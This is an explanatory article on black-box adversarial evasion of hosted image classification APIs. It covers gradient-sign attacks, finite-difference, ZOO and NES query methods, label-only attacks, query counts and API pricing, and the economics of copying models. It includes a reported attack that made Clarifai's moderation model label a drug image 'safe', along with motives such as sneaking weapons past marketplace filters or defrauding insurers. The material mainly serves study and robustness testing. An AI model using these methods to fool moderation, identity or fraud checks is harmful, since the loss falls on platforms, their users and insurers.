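# Black-box evasion of image prediction APIs and the monetisation of machine-learning models

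## What does an image prediction API reveal to someone who queries it?

An image prediction API (application programming interface) lets a program send a picture to a hosted service and receive labels for it, such as "dog" or "traffic light". Each label often comes with a score showing the model's confidence in it. Providers typically charge by the image, and customers use the service to tag photographs, search archives or screen uploads without having to train a model themselves. The model stays on the provider's machines, so customers see only the labels and any scores, as does anyone who signs up to fool the service.

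Small, well-chosen changes to a picture's pixels can make an image classifier return a wrong label, even though a human viewer notices no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Evasion means making a trained model misclassify an input in this way while the model is in use, without changing it. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs and must learn everything from queries. In each query, the attacker sends one image and receives one answer.

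The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning and model extraction. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself during training. In model extraction, the attacker collects the model's answers to learn about the model itself, rather than targeting any single label. Unlike poisoning, extraction and black-box evasion require only the ordinary customer interface.

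### From picture to answer

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) describe three functions applied to these numbers in turn: a preprocessor, a neural network and a postprocessor.

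The preprocessor resizes the image to the one size the network accepts and normalises its values. A caller generally knows neither that size nor the resizing method. This matters because preprocessing may destroy a carefully tuned pattern of pixel changes. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) identifies image compression as a routine step that can badly weaken adversarial examples.

The neural network then computes the prediction through a long chain of simple operations, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. The last operation outputs a vector of probabilities, one for each label in the model's vocabulary, which add up to 1. Juuti and colleagues consider 1,000 or more labels realistic.

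The postprocessor determines how much of that vector the caller receives. It may return every score, but more often it returns only the top k, meaning the k highest-ranked labels with their scores, where k is small. The most restrictive setting is label-only access, in which the caller receives the highest-ranked label without any scores.

Commercial services have offered all of these. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gave three examples from the time. Clarifai's detector for unsafe images returned a single probability, which is the whole output for a yes-or-no question. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top labels, and Google Photos labelled users' pictures without giving scores. Callers can also limit the output of some services. Amazon's Rekognition service lets them set a maximum number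 of labels and a minimum confidence below which it drops a label, and Google documents a similar cap on results for Cloud Vision.

The scores an API returns may not be the network's raw probabilities. In a sample response in AWS's *detect_labels* documentation, one picture of a flower gets both "plant" and "tulip" at a confidence of 99.0562, so the scores cannot be percentages that add up to 100. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that Cloud Vision's scores did not sum to one. An attacker who lowers one such score therefore cannot be sure that another will rise. The caller also may not know which labels exist. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that Cloud Vision usually returned ten labels per image and that the full list of possible labels was largely unknown.

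### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and f(x) for the top label that the service returns. An untargeted attack succeeds when

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

and a targeted attack succeeds when f(x′) = t for a wrong label t that the attacker picked beforehand, under the same limit. The double bars stand for a distance between images, ε is the perturbation limit, and every value in x′ must stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid picture.

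Targeted attacks are harder, and usually more worrying. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) shows an untargeted attack that changes the predicted label of a minibus photograph to "pickup truck". This counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but the mistake is minor at best. Changing the label of the same photograph to "traffic light" took a perturbation almost twelve times as large (7.92 against 0.67, in the L2 distance explained below). An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacks were targeted.

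The literature mostly uses two distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an image has two pixels with values (0.2, 0.5), and an attacker changes them to (0.5, 0.9). The changes are 0.3 and 0.4, so the L∞ distance is 0.4 and the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the attacker had changed only the second pixel, the L2 distance would have been 0.4 and the L∞ distance would have been the same. The L∞ distance does not measure how many pixels change, and attacks that work under an L∞ limit tend to spread a faint pattern over the whole picture.

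Unless stated otherwise, ε refers to the L∞ norm. Ilyas and colleagues used ε = 0.05, which lets each pixel value change by about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary digital image. Brunner uses L2 throughout, so his figures do not convert directly to L∞.

Neither distance measures what people see. Brunner blended a faint husky into a photograph of a lighthouse, and the dog is plainly visible even though no pixel value changed by more than 0.06. A small ε is a convenient proxy for a change nobody would notice, and a good one when ε is very small, but an image can stay within the limit and still look wrong.

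The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Evasion is older. NIST traces it to 2004 work on spam filters and to theoretical work from 1988, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 distance, that makes a network return a chosen label. They found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried, and got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

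In one comparison using handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06, computed to mislead it, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, so an attacker has to find the right direction.

### Finding the direction with the weights in hand

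A classifier with three pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Call the pixels a, b and c, and let the score be

p = σ(2a − b + 0.5c),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier answers "yes" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when 2a − b + 0.5c is above zero. The inputs for which that sum equals zero form the decision boundary, the surface at which the label changes.

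The image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives a sum of 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so p = 0.679 and the label is "yes". An attacker with white-box access wants the label "no" and may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.25.

The attacker uses the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel that gives the rate at which the score rises as that pixel rises. For this classifier it equals p(1 − p) times the weights, or about (0.436, −0.218, 0.109) for pixels a, b and c. To lower the score as far as the limit permits, the attacker lowers a and c and raises b, each by the full 0.25. Only the signs of the gradient matter, because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving a weak pixel less would not let a strong one move further.

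The new image is (0.25, 0.75, 0.25). The sum is now 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.125 = −0.125, p is 0.469, and the label has flipped to "no".

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as a cheap alternative to the earlier search. Their formula for the change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the cost that training tries to keep low and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image. Raising the cost of the correct answer "yes" amounts to lowering p, so the formula produces the same step. For a deep network the method is an approximation, since the gradient itself changes along the way. For logistic regression, the family to which the three-pixel classifier belongs, it is exact, and no other change within the limit does more damage.

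The attacker had little margin for error. The step lowers the sum, which started at 0.75, by ε times the total size of the weights, or 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875. Any ε below about 0.214 would have failed. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 0.25, only this one flips the label.

With more pixels, a much smaller ε is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model the shift grows as ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Suppose a linear classifier takes the 150,528 values of a colour photograph and its weights average 0.01 in size. Changing each value by an ε of 0.007, which is too small to see, shifts the sum by about 10.5. That could lower a score from 0.993 to 0.004.

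Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and offered the success of their crude method as evidence. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Changes of that size would be obvious in a photograph, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. They also got GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, to change a label at ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Whether linearity is the whole explanation remains open. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that theorists are still studying the phenomenon.

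### The same problem without the weights

Every part of that calculation used the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, which a customer of a prediction API does not have. The black-box problem is to find the step from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), or one that works as well, by sending images and reading the answers. With three pixels, an attacker could try all eight combinations of raising or lowering each pixel, but a colour photograph with 150,528 pixel values has 2 to the power of 150,528 combinations.

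An attacker usually knows more than the term "black box" suggests. Brunner notes that outsiders typically know the task, some of the possible labels and perhaps something about the training data, and that some researchers therefore prefer the term "grey box". This limited knowledge can greatly reduce the effort an attack requires.

Researchers usually sort the methods into three families, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) does. Score-based attacks use the way confidence scores shift when the image changes to infer which direction to change it in. Label-only attacks, which much of the literature calls decision-based, cannot do this because the label stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary, so they have to search for that boundary. Transfer attacks compute the change on a surrogate model that the attacker holds, and rely on the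 tendency of adversarial examples to fool other models too.

Ilyas and colleagues found that withholding scores made an attack take far more queries but did not prevent it. They ran targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 on a single network that classifies photographs. The median number of queries per image was 11,550 when the service returned all scores, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million when it returned only the label. Success rates fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.6% and then 90%, although the label-only figure comes from 100 images rather than 1,000.

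Those counts date from 2018, and methods have improved since. NIST says recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still reports up to tens of thousands for decision-based attacks. The two figures need not conflict, since an untargeted attack with a large ε is much easier than a targeted attack with a small ε.

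## How do hosted models earn money, and who gains by fooling or copying them?

A provider spends a lot of money training an image classifier before anyone pays for a prediction. It has to gather and label pictures, pay for computing and employ people to try versions that fail. Once the model works, each prediction takes only a little computing time. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, describe a business model that follows from this, in which the provider spreads the training cost over the charges for later predictions.

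Some companies charge by subscription or by the hour instead of by the image. Clarifai used to sell subscriptions, starting at $30 a month for up to 30,000 calls and $300 a month for up to 100,000. Amazon bills by the hour for image models that customers train on their own pictures. A company can also put the model inside another product and charge nothing for the labels, as Google did with Google Photos.

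In 2016 some services let customers upload data, have a model trained on it, and charge other people to query the model. Of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues compared, Google and a smaller company, BigML, offered this feature, while Amazon, Microsoft and PredictionIO, an open-source framework, did not. Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML's ranged from $0.10 to $5, depending on the user's subscription. These services handled many kinds of data, including credit records and images, so their prices illustrate the business model but are not a reliable guide to the price of labelling photographs.

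### What a label costs

Providers charge similar prices for general image labelling. The table uses Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, Microsoft's *Azure AI Services* price list for China and Clarifai's price list, each as of the date shown.

| Service | Date | First paid tier, per 1,000 images | Lowest listed rate, per 1,000 images | Free allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
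| Google Cloud Vision | 8 September 2025 | $1.50 | $1.00, above 5 million a month | 1,000 images a month |
| Amazon Rekognition | 11 July 2026 | $1.00 | $0.25, above 35 million a month | 1,000 images a month for a year; up to $200 in credit for customers who joined from 15 July 2025 |
| Azure AI Vision (China) | 8 July 2026 | ¥6.36 | ¥4.13, above 10 million a month | 5,000 images a month |
| Clarifai, pre-trained model | 21 February 2026 | $1.20 | $1.20 | 14-day trial |

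At seven yuan to the dollar, the Azure price comes to about 91 US cents.

Bills can be higher than the table suggests, because providers charge separately for each kind of analysis. Microsoft's *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools* counts one call for tagging, face detection and adult-content detection as three transactions.

Discounts for heavy users have grown. During Cloud Vision's beta period, 9to5Google reported a price of $2 per 1,000 for label detection above five million images, twice the current rate. Amazon charged $0.40 per 1,000 at its highest volumes before it cut prices in 2021, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021). Its price for the first million images is still $1.00 per 1,000, as it was before the cut. Some providers have also reduced free use. Amazon's free monthly allowance has fallen from 5,000 images in 2021 to 1,000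 now, and Clarifai retired its free plan in February 2026, according to its *Release 12.1* (2026).

Some providers are now leaving this business. Microsoft will retire its Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028 and suggests general-purpose GPT models among the replacements. AWS (2026) closed Rekognition's batch image moderation to new customers from 30 April 2026, although existing customers can keep using it. Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026) announced that the company's core team would join the cloud company Nebius, which is licensing Clarifai's technology for running models but not its older computer-vision models. Raidová (2026), who works for the competitor Ximilar, wrote in *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* that all Clarifai services would end on 17 July 2026. She also wrote that Nebius was acquiring Clarifai's models, which contradicts Clarifai's account. The Clarifai prices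 above may therefore be out of date.

### How many queries pay for a model

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any provider's accounts. Suppose that training a model costs $1 million, that customers pay $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and that answering 1,000 queries costs the provider $0.50. Write F for the training cost, p for the price of one query and c for the cost of answering it. The number of queries needed to recover the training cost is

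N = F / (p − c) = 1,000,000 / (0.0015 − 0.0005) = 1,000,000,000.

The provider has to sell a billion queries to break even. Ignoring the free allowance, a thousand customers who each send 100,000 images a month would reach that total in ten months.

The result depends heavily on the gap between price and serving cost. If competition pushes the price down to $1.00, the gap halves and the provider needs two billion queries. If the price stays the same but the serving cost is $0.25, the provider needs 800 million. The lower serving cost is probably more realistic for a large provider, since Amazon sells its highest-volume labelling at $0.25 per 1,000 images and is unlikely to lose money on every image. AWS also gives the example of a customer running 440,000 images a day through a custom model in 44 machine-hours. At $4 an hour, that is $0.40 per 1,000 images, including any profit Amazon makes.

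Providers give queries away because one paying customer can cover the cost of many free users. In the same example, a visitor who never pays costs the provider 50 cents a month for 1,000 free queries, while one who goes on to send 100,000 queries a month brings in about $148.

### Why someone would copy a model

Someone who copies the model avoids the $1 million training cost. In the example, a rival with an equally good copy could charge $0.75 per 1,000 queries and make a profit of $0.25 per 1,000 from the first day, minus the cost of making the copy. If the original provider matched that price, it would need four billion queries to recover its training cost. The provider can earn fees from the model only while customers have no cheaper way to get the same answers. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argue that an owner who wants to charge for predictions has to keep the model confidential.

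Customers can have the same motive without wanting to sell anything. A business that labels 50 million images a month would pay about $52,500 at Google's list prices. Running a copy at $0.50 per 1,000 images would cost it $25,000. A business with 20,000 images a month would save less than $20, which would hardly justify the effort. Avoiding fees is therefore a weak motive for nearly everyone except heavy users and resellers. The section on model extraction covers how much a copy costs to make and how faithful it is.

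Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways of avoiding the fees. In the first, one customer steals a model that another has put up for sale and uses it for free. In the second, a customer extracts a model trained on their own data. Some services kept such models on the service's machines, expecting to recover the cost of training from the customer's later queries. A customer who extracted the model could pay for the training and then stop querying, leaving the service at a loss. This works only if training and extraction together cost less than the queries would have.

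They also describe two motives for copying a model that are unrelated to fees. A copied model can leak information about its training data, which may include private records. Someone who studies a copy of a spam or malware detector may also learn how to evade the original.

Providers guard against copying by keeping the model on their own machines and by restricting its use by contract. Clarifai's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its services, extract data from them or use them to build competing products. However, the company was willing to sell copies to large customers, and listed full model exports among the features of its enterprise plan.

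### Why someone would fool a model

A wrong label becomes valuable only when a person or program acts on it, for instance by accepting a listing, publishing a picture or paying a claim. Whoever wanted that decision gains, and the loss usually falls on whoever relied on the label.

Content moderation is the clearest example of how people gain by fooling an image service. An online marketplace might send each uploaded photograph to a prediction API and reject those labelled as weapons. A seller who alters a photograph of a weapon so that the API labels it "tool" gets the listing and perhaps the sale. The marketplace may lose the trust of its users and advertisers or face legal trouble, and buyers see something it had promised to keep out. Advertisers of banned goods and people who post abusive images want harmless labels for the same reason.

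The API provider still collects its fee when the label is wrong, and its customer, the marketplace, bears the first loss. The seller may not be a customer of the API, and may just upload pictures to the marketplace and learn only whether each one was accepted. If he knew which provider the marketplace used, he could open his own account there and practise fooling its model. Practice would help less if the marketplace had adjusted the model to its own rules, which AWS lets customers do with as few as 20 labelled images.

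In phishing, a criminal sets up a web page that imitates another, such as a bank's login page. Some filters compare a page's appearance, especially its logo, with the pages of well-known companies, and block it if it looks like a bank's but has a different address. The criminal gains if the filter fails to recognise the logo but people still do. The customers who type in their passwords lose, as do the bank, which may have to refund them, and the company that sold the filter.

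Attackers can gain by making an identity check report a false match or miss a real one. An impostor who wants to open a bank account in someone else's name needs a targeted attack, which makes the system match his face to that particular person. If it succeeds, the bank and the person impersonated lose. Someone on a watch list needs only an untargeted attack, which makes the system miss him, and whoever relies on the list loses.

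Impostors can also try to fool an identity check with a printed photograph, a mask or a deepfake video, which may be easier than computing the faint pixel changes of an adversarial example. AWS sells a separate check that looks for such fakes, whether they are held up to the camera or fed into the system in a way that bypasses it, at $0.015 each for the first 500,000 checks a month. That is 15 times what Amazon charges to label an image, which suggests that customers will pay much more for an answer when fraud is a concern.

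In medical billing, the attacker may be a doctor or hospital that the insurer has good reason to trust. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, pointed out that some doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes that overstate what they did, a practice known as upcoding. An insurer might respond by asking for an image and using a classifier to decide whether it supports the claim. A dermatologist could then alter a photograph of a harmless mole so that the classifier calls it malignant, and collect payment for removing it. The insurer loses money, which its policyholders eventually make up. The patient may lose more, if an operation was unnecessary or a false cancer diagnosis stays in the record. They argued from incentives and did not establish that anyone had committed this fraud.

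Success means different things in these cases. The weapons seller needs almost any label that is not on the banned list. The dermatologist needs a specific diagnosis, so he must mount a targeted attack if the classifier has many possible diagnoses. If it returns only "malignant" or "benign", there is just one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

Some people fool classifiers without wanting to harm anyone. A marketplace may try to fool its own moderation system before a dishonest seller does, and researchers attack models to measure how robust they are. Other people alter photographs of themselves before posting them so that a face-search company cannot match them to a name. The company loses a match it could have sold, but many people would side with the person in the photograph. The same alteration could help a fugitive, and the provider cannot tell the two uses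 apart from the image alone.

Researchers can avoid harming others when they test these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, not other customers' models, and reported the results to the affected services in February 2016. Even so, terms like Clarifai's, which forbid customers to circumvent usage limits or seek the underlying algorithms, could make honest testers hesitate.

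### What attracts customers also helps attackers

Free allowances and open sign-up pages let developers try an image service right away, without a sales call, but they give attackers the same access. An eligible customer who received Amazon's full $200 credit and spent it all on labels at the first-tier price could label 200,000 images. Microsoft's free tier is smaller and slower, at 5,000 images a month and 20 a minute, but someone working at full speed could use up the month's allowance in a little over four hours.

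Low prices and volume discounts create the same conflict. Honest customers with large archives want to pay less per image as their volume grows, but that discount also makes the later queries of an extraction attack cheaper. The provider earns money from an attacker's queries, but at $1.00 per 1,000, someone who sends 100,000 pictures pays only about $100. That is less than the provider loses if the attack drives away a large moderation customer.

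The conflict over confidence scores is harder to settle because customers use them. A marketplace might reject a picture that scores above 0.9 for "weapon", send anything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and publish the rest. It could not set those thresholds with labels alone. But the scores can also guide an attacker. All the services in the 2016 comparison except PredictionIO returned them, and Tramèr and colleagues relied on them for their most successful extraction attacks. Removing the scores slowed copying but did not prevent it, and Ilyas and colleagues found something similar for evasion.

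Providers have reason to care about attacks because they sell moderation and identity checks on the promise of reliable answers, and a customer that keeps finding weapons in its listings can go elsewhere. But a provider benefits from open access whenever it gains a customer, while the harm from an attack may fall on someone else and go unnoticed for months. A provider guided by sales will therefore tend to leave access more open than its moderation customers would choose.

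### Does charging for a model make it a target?

Charging for a model creates one kind of attacker, someone who copies it to avoid the fees. If the model were free, a rival would also find it harder to profit from selling cheap answers. Fees matter much less to attackers with other motives.

People can gain by fooling a model even when its owner doesn't charge for each prediction. Many email services include a spam filter without charging for each message it checks, but spammers still attack it because a message that gets through may earn them money. An openly published image model is a clearer example. Anyone can download it, so there is no secret to steal and no fee to avoid. If a marketplace uses that model to screen its listings, a dishonest seller still has a reason to fool it, and can study its weights while doing so.

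The reverse case is a paid service that sorts holiday photographs into beaches and mountains. A heavy user might want a copy, but it is hard to think of anyone who would profit from having a beach labelled as a mountain.

The price of a label also does not measure how much depends on it. Google Cloud charges $1.50 per 1,000 images to detect explicit content, but includes this free when the customer also buys label detection. The label that a dishonest uploader most wants to change can therefore add nothing to the customer's bill.

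Per-query fees give some people a reason to copy a model, but they also protect it a little by making both copying and evasion more expensive. An attacker who needs many queries has to pay for them, usually through an account with a payment method attached, whereas queries to a free service take only time. The motive for evasion depends far more on what the label decides than on the fee, so a free filter on a profitable marketplace may need more protection than an expensive model that nobody has a reason to fool.

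## How can confidence scores guide an attack?

A small change to an image usually shifts a classifier's confidence scores a little, even if the top label stays the same. An attacker can use many such shifts to estimate the gradient that white-box access would give directly.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

Write s(x) for the score of the current label on image x. Suppose the attacker raises pixel i by a small amount h, sends the image, then lowers the same pixel by h and sends it again. To a good approximation the two scores are

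s(x + heᵢ) ≈ s(x) + hgᵢ + ½h²cᵢ

s(x − heᵢ) ≈ s(x) − hgᵢ + ½h²cᵢ

where eᵢ marks pixel i, gᵢ is the slope the attacker wants, and cᵢ is the curvature, or the rate at which the slope itself changes. Subtracting one line from the other removes both s(x) and the curvature, which leaves

gᵢ ≈ [s(x + heᵢ) − s(x − heᵢ)] / 2h.

This is the central finite difference. Its error shrinks with the square of h, so halving h makes the error about four times smaller.

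The three-pixel classifier has the score p = σ(2a − b + 0.5c), and the attacker starts from the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Raising pixel a by 0.01 gives a score of 0.683521, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.674805. Dividing the difference, 0.008716, by 0.02 gives a slope of about 0.436, which matches the figure computed earlier from the weights. Four more queries give slopes of −0.218 for pixel b and 0.109 for pixel c. After six queries, the attacker has the whole gradient and can take the same step as before, to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25), where the label flips to "no".

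The attacker can't make h too small, because the change in the score may disappear when the service rounds it. If this classifier reported only two decimal places, the scores for pixel b would both be 0.68 and its slope would appear to be zero.

It also helps to work with the logarithms of the scores. A well-trained network often gives nearly all its confidence to one label, so the other scores hardly seem to move. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, therefore had their targeted attack lower the quantity

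max over i ≠ t of log sᵢ(x) − log sₜ(x),

where sᵢ is the score for label i and t is the target label. Once this falls below zero, the target has the highest score and the attack has succeeded. In the three-pixel classifier, log(p/(1 − p)) is exactly 2a − b + 0.5c, so the finite difference for pixel a comes to exactly 2. In a recent attack by Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, using logarithms cut the average from 579 queries to 107 on small colour pictures.

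### The cost for a full-sized photograph

Measuring the slopes of all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph takes 301,056 queries. At $1.50 per 1,000 images, that single gradient would cost about $450. It would also become inaccurate as soon as the attacker used it to change the image, because a deep network's slopes vary with the image.

Many experiments use Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Its input images are larger, at 299 by 299 pixels, and Chen and colleagues reported that estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. They added that a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps.

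The direct method is practical on very small images. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures with 3,072 values each). A single untargeted step took 1,568 queries on MNIST and succeeded 92.9% of the time at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it took 6,144 queries and succeeded 86.0% of the time at ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. Repeating the step raised both success rates to 100% but took more than 60,000 queries per image. They found that these attacks did about as well as white-box attacks of the same kind, which use the true gradient.

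Luckily for the attacker, a much rougher gradient is often enough. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, took the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs by coin toss. One step at ε = 0.05 in that direction still left more than 60% of images misclassified. (The images were a random sample, so the figure probably includes some that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.)

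The earlier linear classifier, with 150,528 values and weights averaging 0.01 in size, shows why. A perfect step at ε = 0.05 would shift its sum by about 75. If only 20% of the signs are correct and the rest are random, the random ones nearly cancel out, leaving a shift of about 15, which is still far more than the attacker needs. With only three pixels, every sign has to be right.

### Measuring fewer slopes

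Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO (zeroth order optimisation), uses coordinate descent to avoid measuring the full gradient. It picks a pixel value at random, measures its slope with two queries, changes that value and moves on to another. In practice it handles 128 values at a time, so the attacker can start improving the image after a few hundred queries instead of half a million.

ZOO first searches for a small 32-by-32-pixel pattern and enlarges it to cover the photograph, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If progress stalls, it moves to a finer 64-by-64 pattern. It also samples more often from regions where earlier changes were large, since the main object usually matters more than the corners. In one targeted attack on a photograph of a bagel, the coarse pattern failed to change the label but showed which regions to concentrate on.

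ZOO still needed many queries, about 1.5 million per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10, according to Bhagoji and colleagues. They instead changed several randomly chosen pixels together and assigned each one the group's average slope. With groups of eight, estimating one gradient on CIFAR-10 took 768 queries instead of 6,144.

Grouping can give a pixel the wrong sign. In the three-pixel classifier, pixels a and b have slopes of 0.436 and −0.218, which average 0.109. An attacker who grouped them would therefore move b the wrong way. With grouping, the success rate of a single step fell from 86.0% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10. The mistakes mattered much less when the attack took ten steps with new random groups at each step, and it succeeded on 99.0% of images with 7,680 queries each.

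Bhagoji and colleagues also tried random grouping on a commercial service. They attacked Clarifai's model for detecting unsafe images with 21 pictures of their choice and succeeded on 20 of them (95.2%). Each took about 200 queries and a minute. In a separate example, Clarifai's content moderation model labelled a photograph of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, it labelled the altered version "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although people could still see what it showed. The limit was ε = 16/255, or about 0.06. One more failure would have lowered the success rate to about 90%, so the trial shows that the attack could work on a live service in about 2017 but gives only a rough idea of how often.

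### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change every pixel at once. The attacker draws a pattern u of random numbers, one for each pixel value, adds a little of it to the image for one query and subtracts the same amount for the next. After n such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = (1/2nh) Σ uⱼ [s(x + huⱼ) − s(x − huⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the n patterns. Patterns that raise the score count positively and those that lower it count negatively, in proportion to how much they do so.

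To see why this works, note that each difference divided by 2h is approximately the slope along u, which equals u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + u₃g₃ and so on. Multiplying by u gives, for the first pixel,

u₁²g₁ + u₁u₂g₂ + u₁u₃g₃ + …

The random numbers are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so over many patterns u₁² averages 1 and products such as u₁u₂ average 0. This leaves only g₁, and the same holds for every other pixel.

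In the three-pixel classifier, suppose the patterns contain only +1 and −1. The pattern (1, −1, 1) has a slope of 0.763 and contributes (0.763, −0.763, 0.763). The pattern (1, 1, −1) has a slope of 0.109 and contributes (0.109, 0.109, −0.109). After these four queries, the average is (0.436, −0.327, 0.327), which has the same signs as the gradient. Adding the patterns (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) brings the average to the exact gradient, (0.436, −0.218, 0.109). That takes eight queries, two more than measuring each pixel separately, so random directions save queries only if the attacker can stop early.

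Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries for each gradient estimate on Inception-v3. At each step, they changed every pixel by a small amount according to the sign of the estimate, keeping the image within ε of the original. By a rough calculation, such an estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the errors in successive estimates are unrelated, so they largely cancel over many steps while the small correct part accumulates. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

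Researchers disagree about how good random directions are. Bhagoji and colleagues tested a closely related method on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded on 88.0% of images, compared with 99.0% for their pixel groups with the same 7,680 queries. However, they used only two queries on each step and found the method sensitive to the choice of step size, so the gap may come from how they divided up the queries. In their work on priors, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

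### When the service returns only its top labels

The attack works by raising the target label's score, but a service that returns only its top labels may not give a score for the target. For example, a photograph of skiers gets no score for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with a photograph of a dog and gradually changing it to look like the photograph of skiers.

Their method alternates between reducing the largest change allowed to any pixel and using NES to raise the target label's score within that limit. Each reduction brings the image closer to the original photograph, but goes only as far as the target label stays in the returned list. Raising the score then allows a further reduction. In their experiments, the limit started at 0.5 and fell in steps of 0.001 to 0.05. If the target label dropped out of the list, the attack tried a smaller change to the image, and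 if that also failed, it relaxed the limit and continued with finer reductions.

With label-only access, the researchers had to construct a score. They added faint random noise to the image many times and counted how often the copies kept the target label. Nearly all copies of an image well inside the target label's region keep the label, while many copies of an image near the decision boundary lose it. The count can therefore replace the confidence score in the same procedure. Each count took 50 queries and each gradient estimate needed 50 counts, so one estimate required 2,500 queries.

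Published query counts for these attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the version of the work. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports means, while the 2018 version reports the medians given earlier. All the figures below are for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05.

| Scores returned | Version | Success rate | Queries per image |
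|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2017 | 99.2% | 24,780 (mean) |
| All | 2018 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Top ten | 2017 | 95.5% | 104,342 (mean) |
| Top one | 2018 | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| None | 2018 | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

The mean for full scores is more than twice the median, probably because a few images needed far more queries than the rest. Confusing the two measures could lead to the absurd conclusion that an attacker with ten scores needs twice as many queries as one with a single score. A third figure for NES, 1,735 queries, comes from the later work on priors. It is an average for untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries, excluding the 22.2% of images on which the attack failed.

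Real services may resize or crop a picture, so Ilyas and colleagues also looked for images that would survive similar changes. They made ten that stayed adversarial when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. On average, 95.7% of the rotated copies got the target label, but each image took 3.78 million queries at ε = 0.1.

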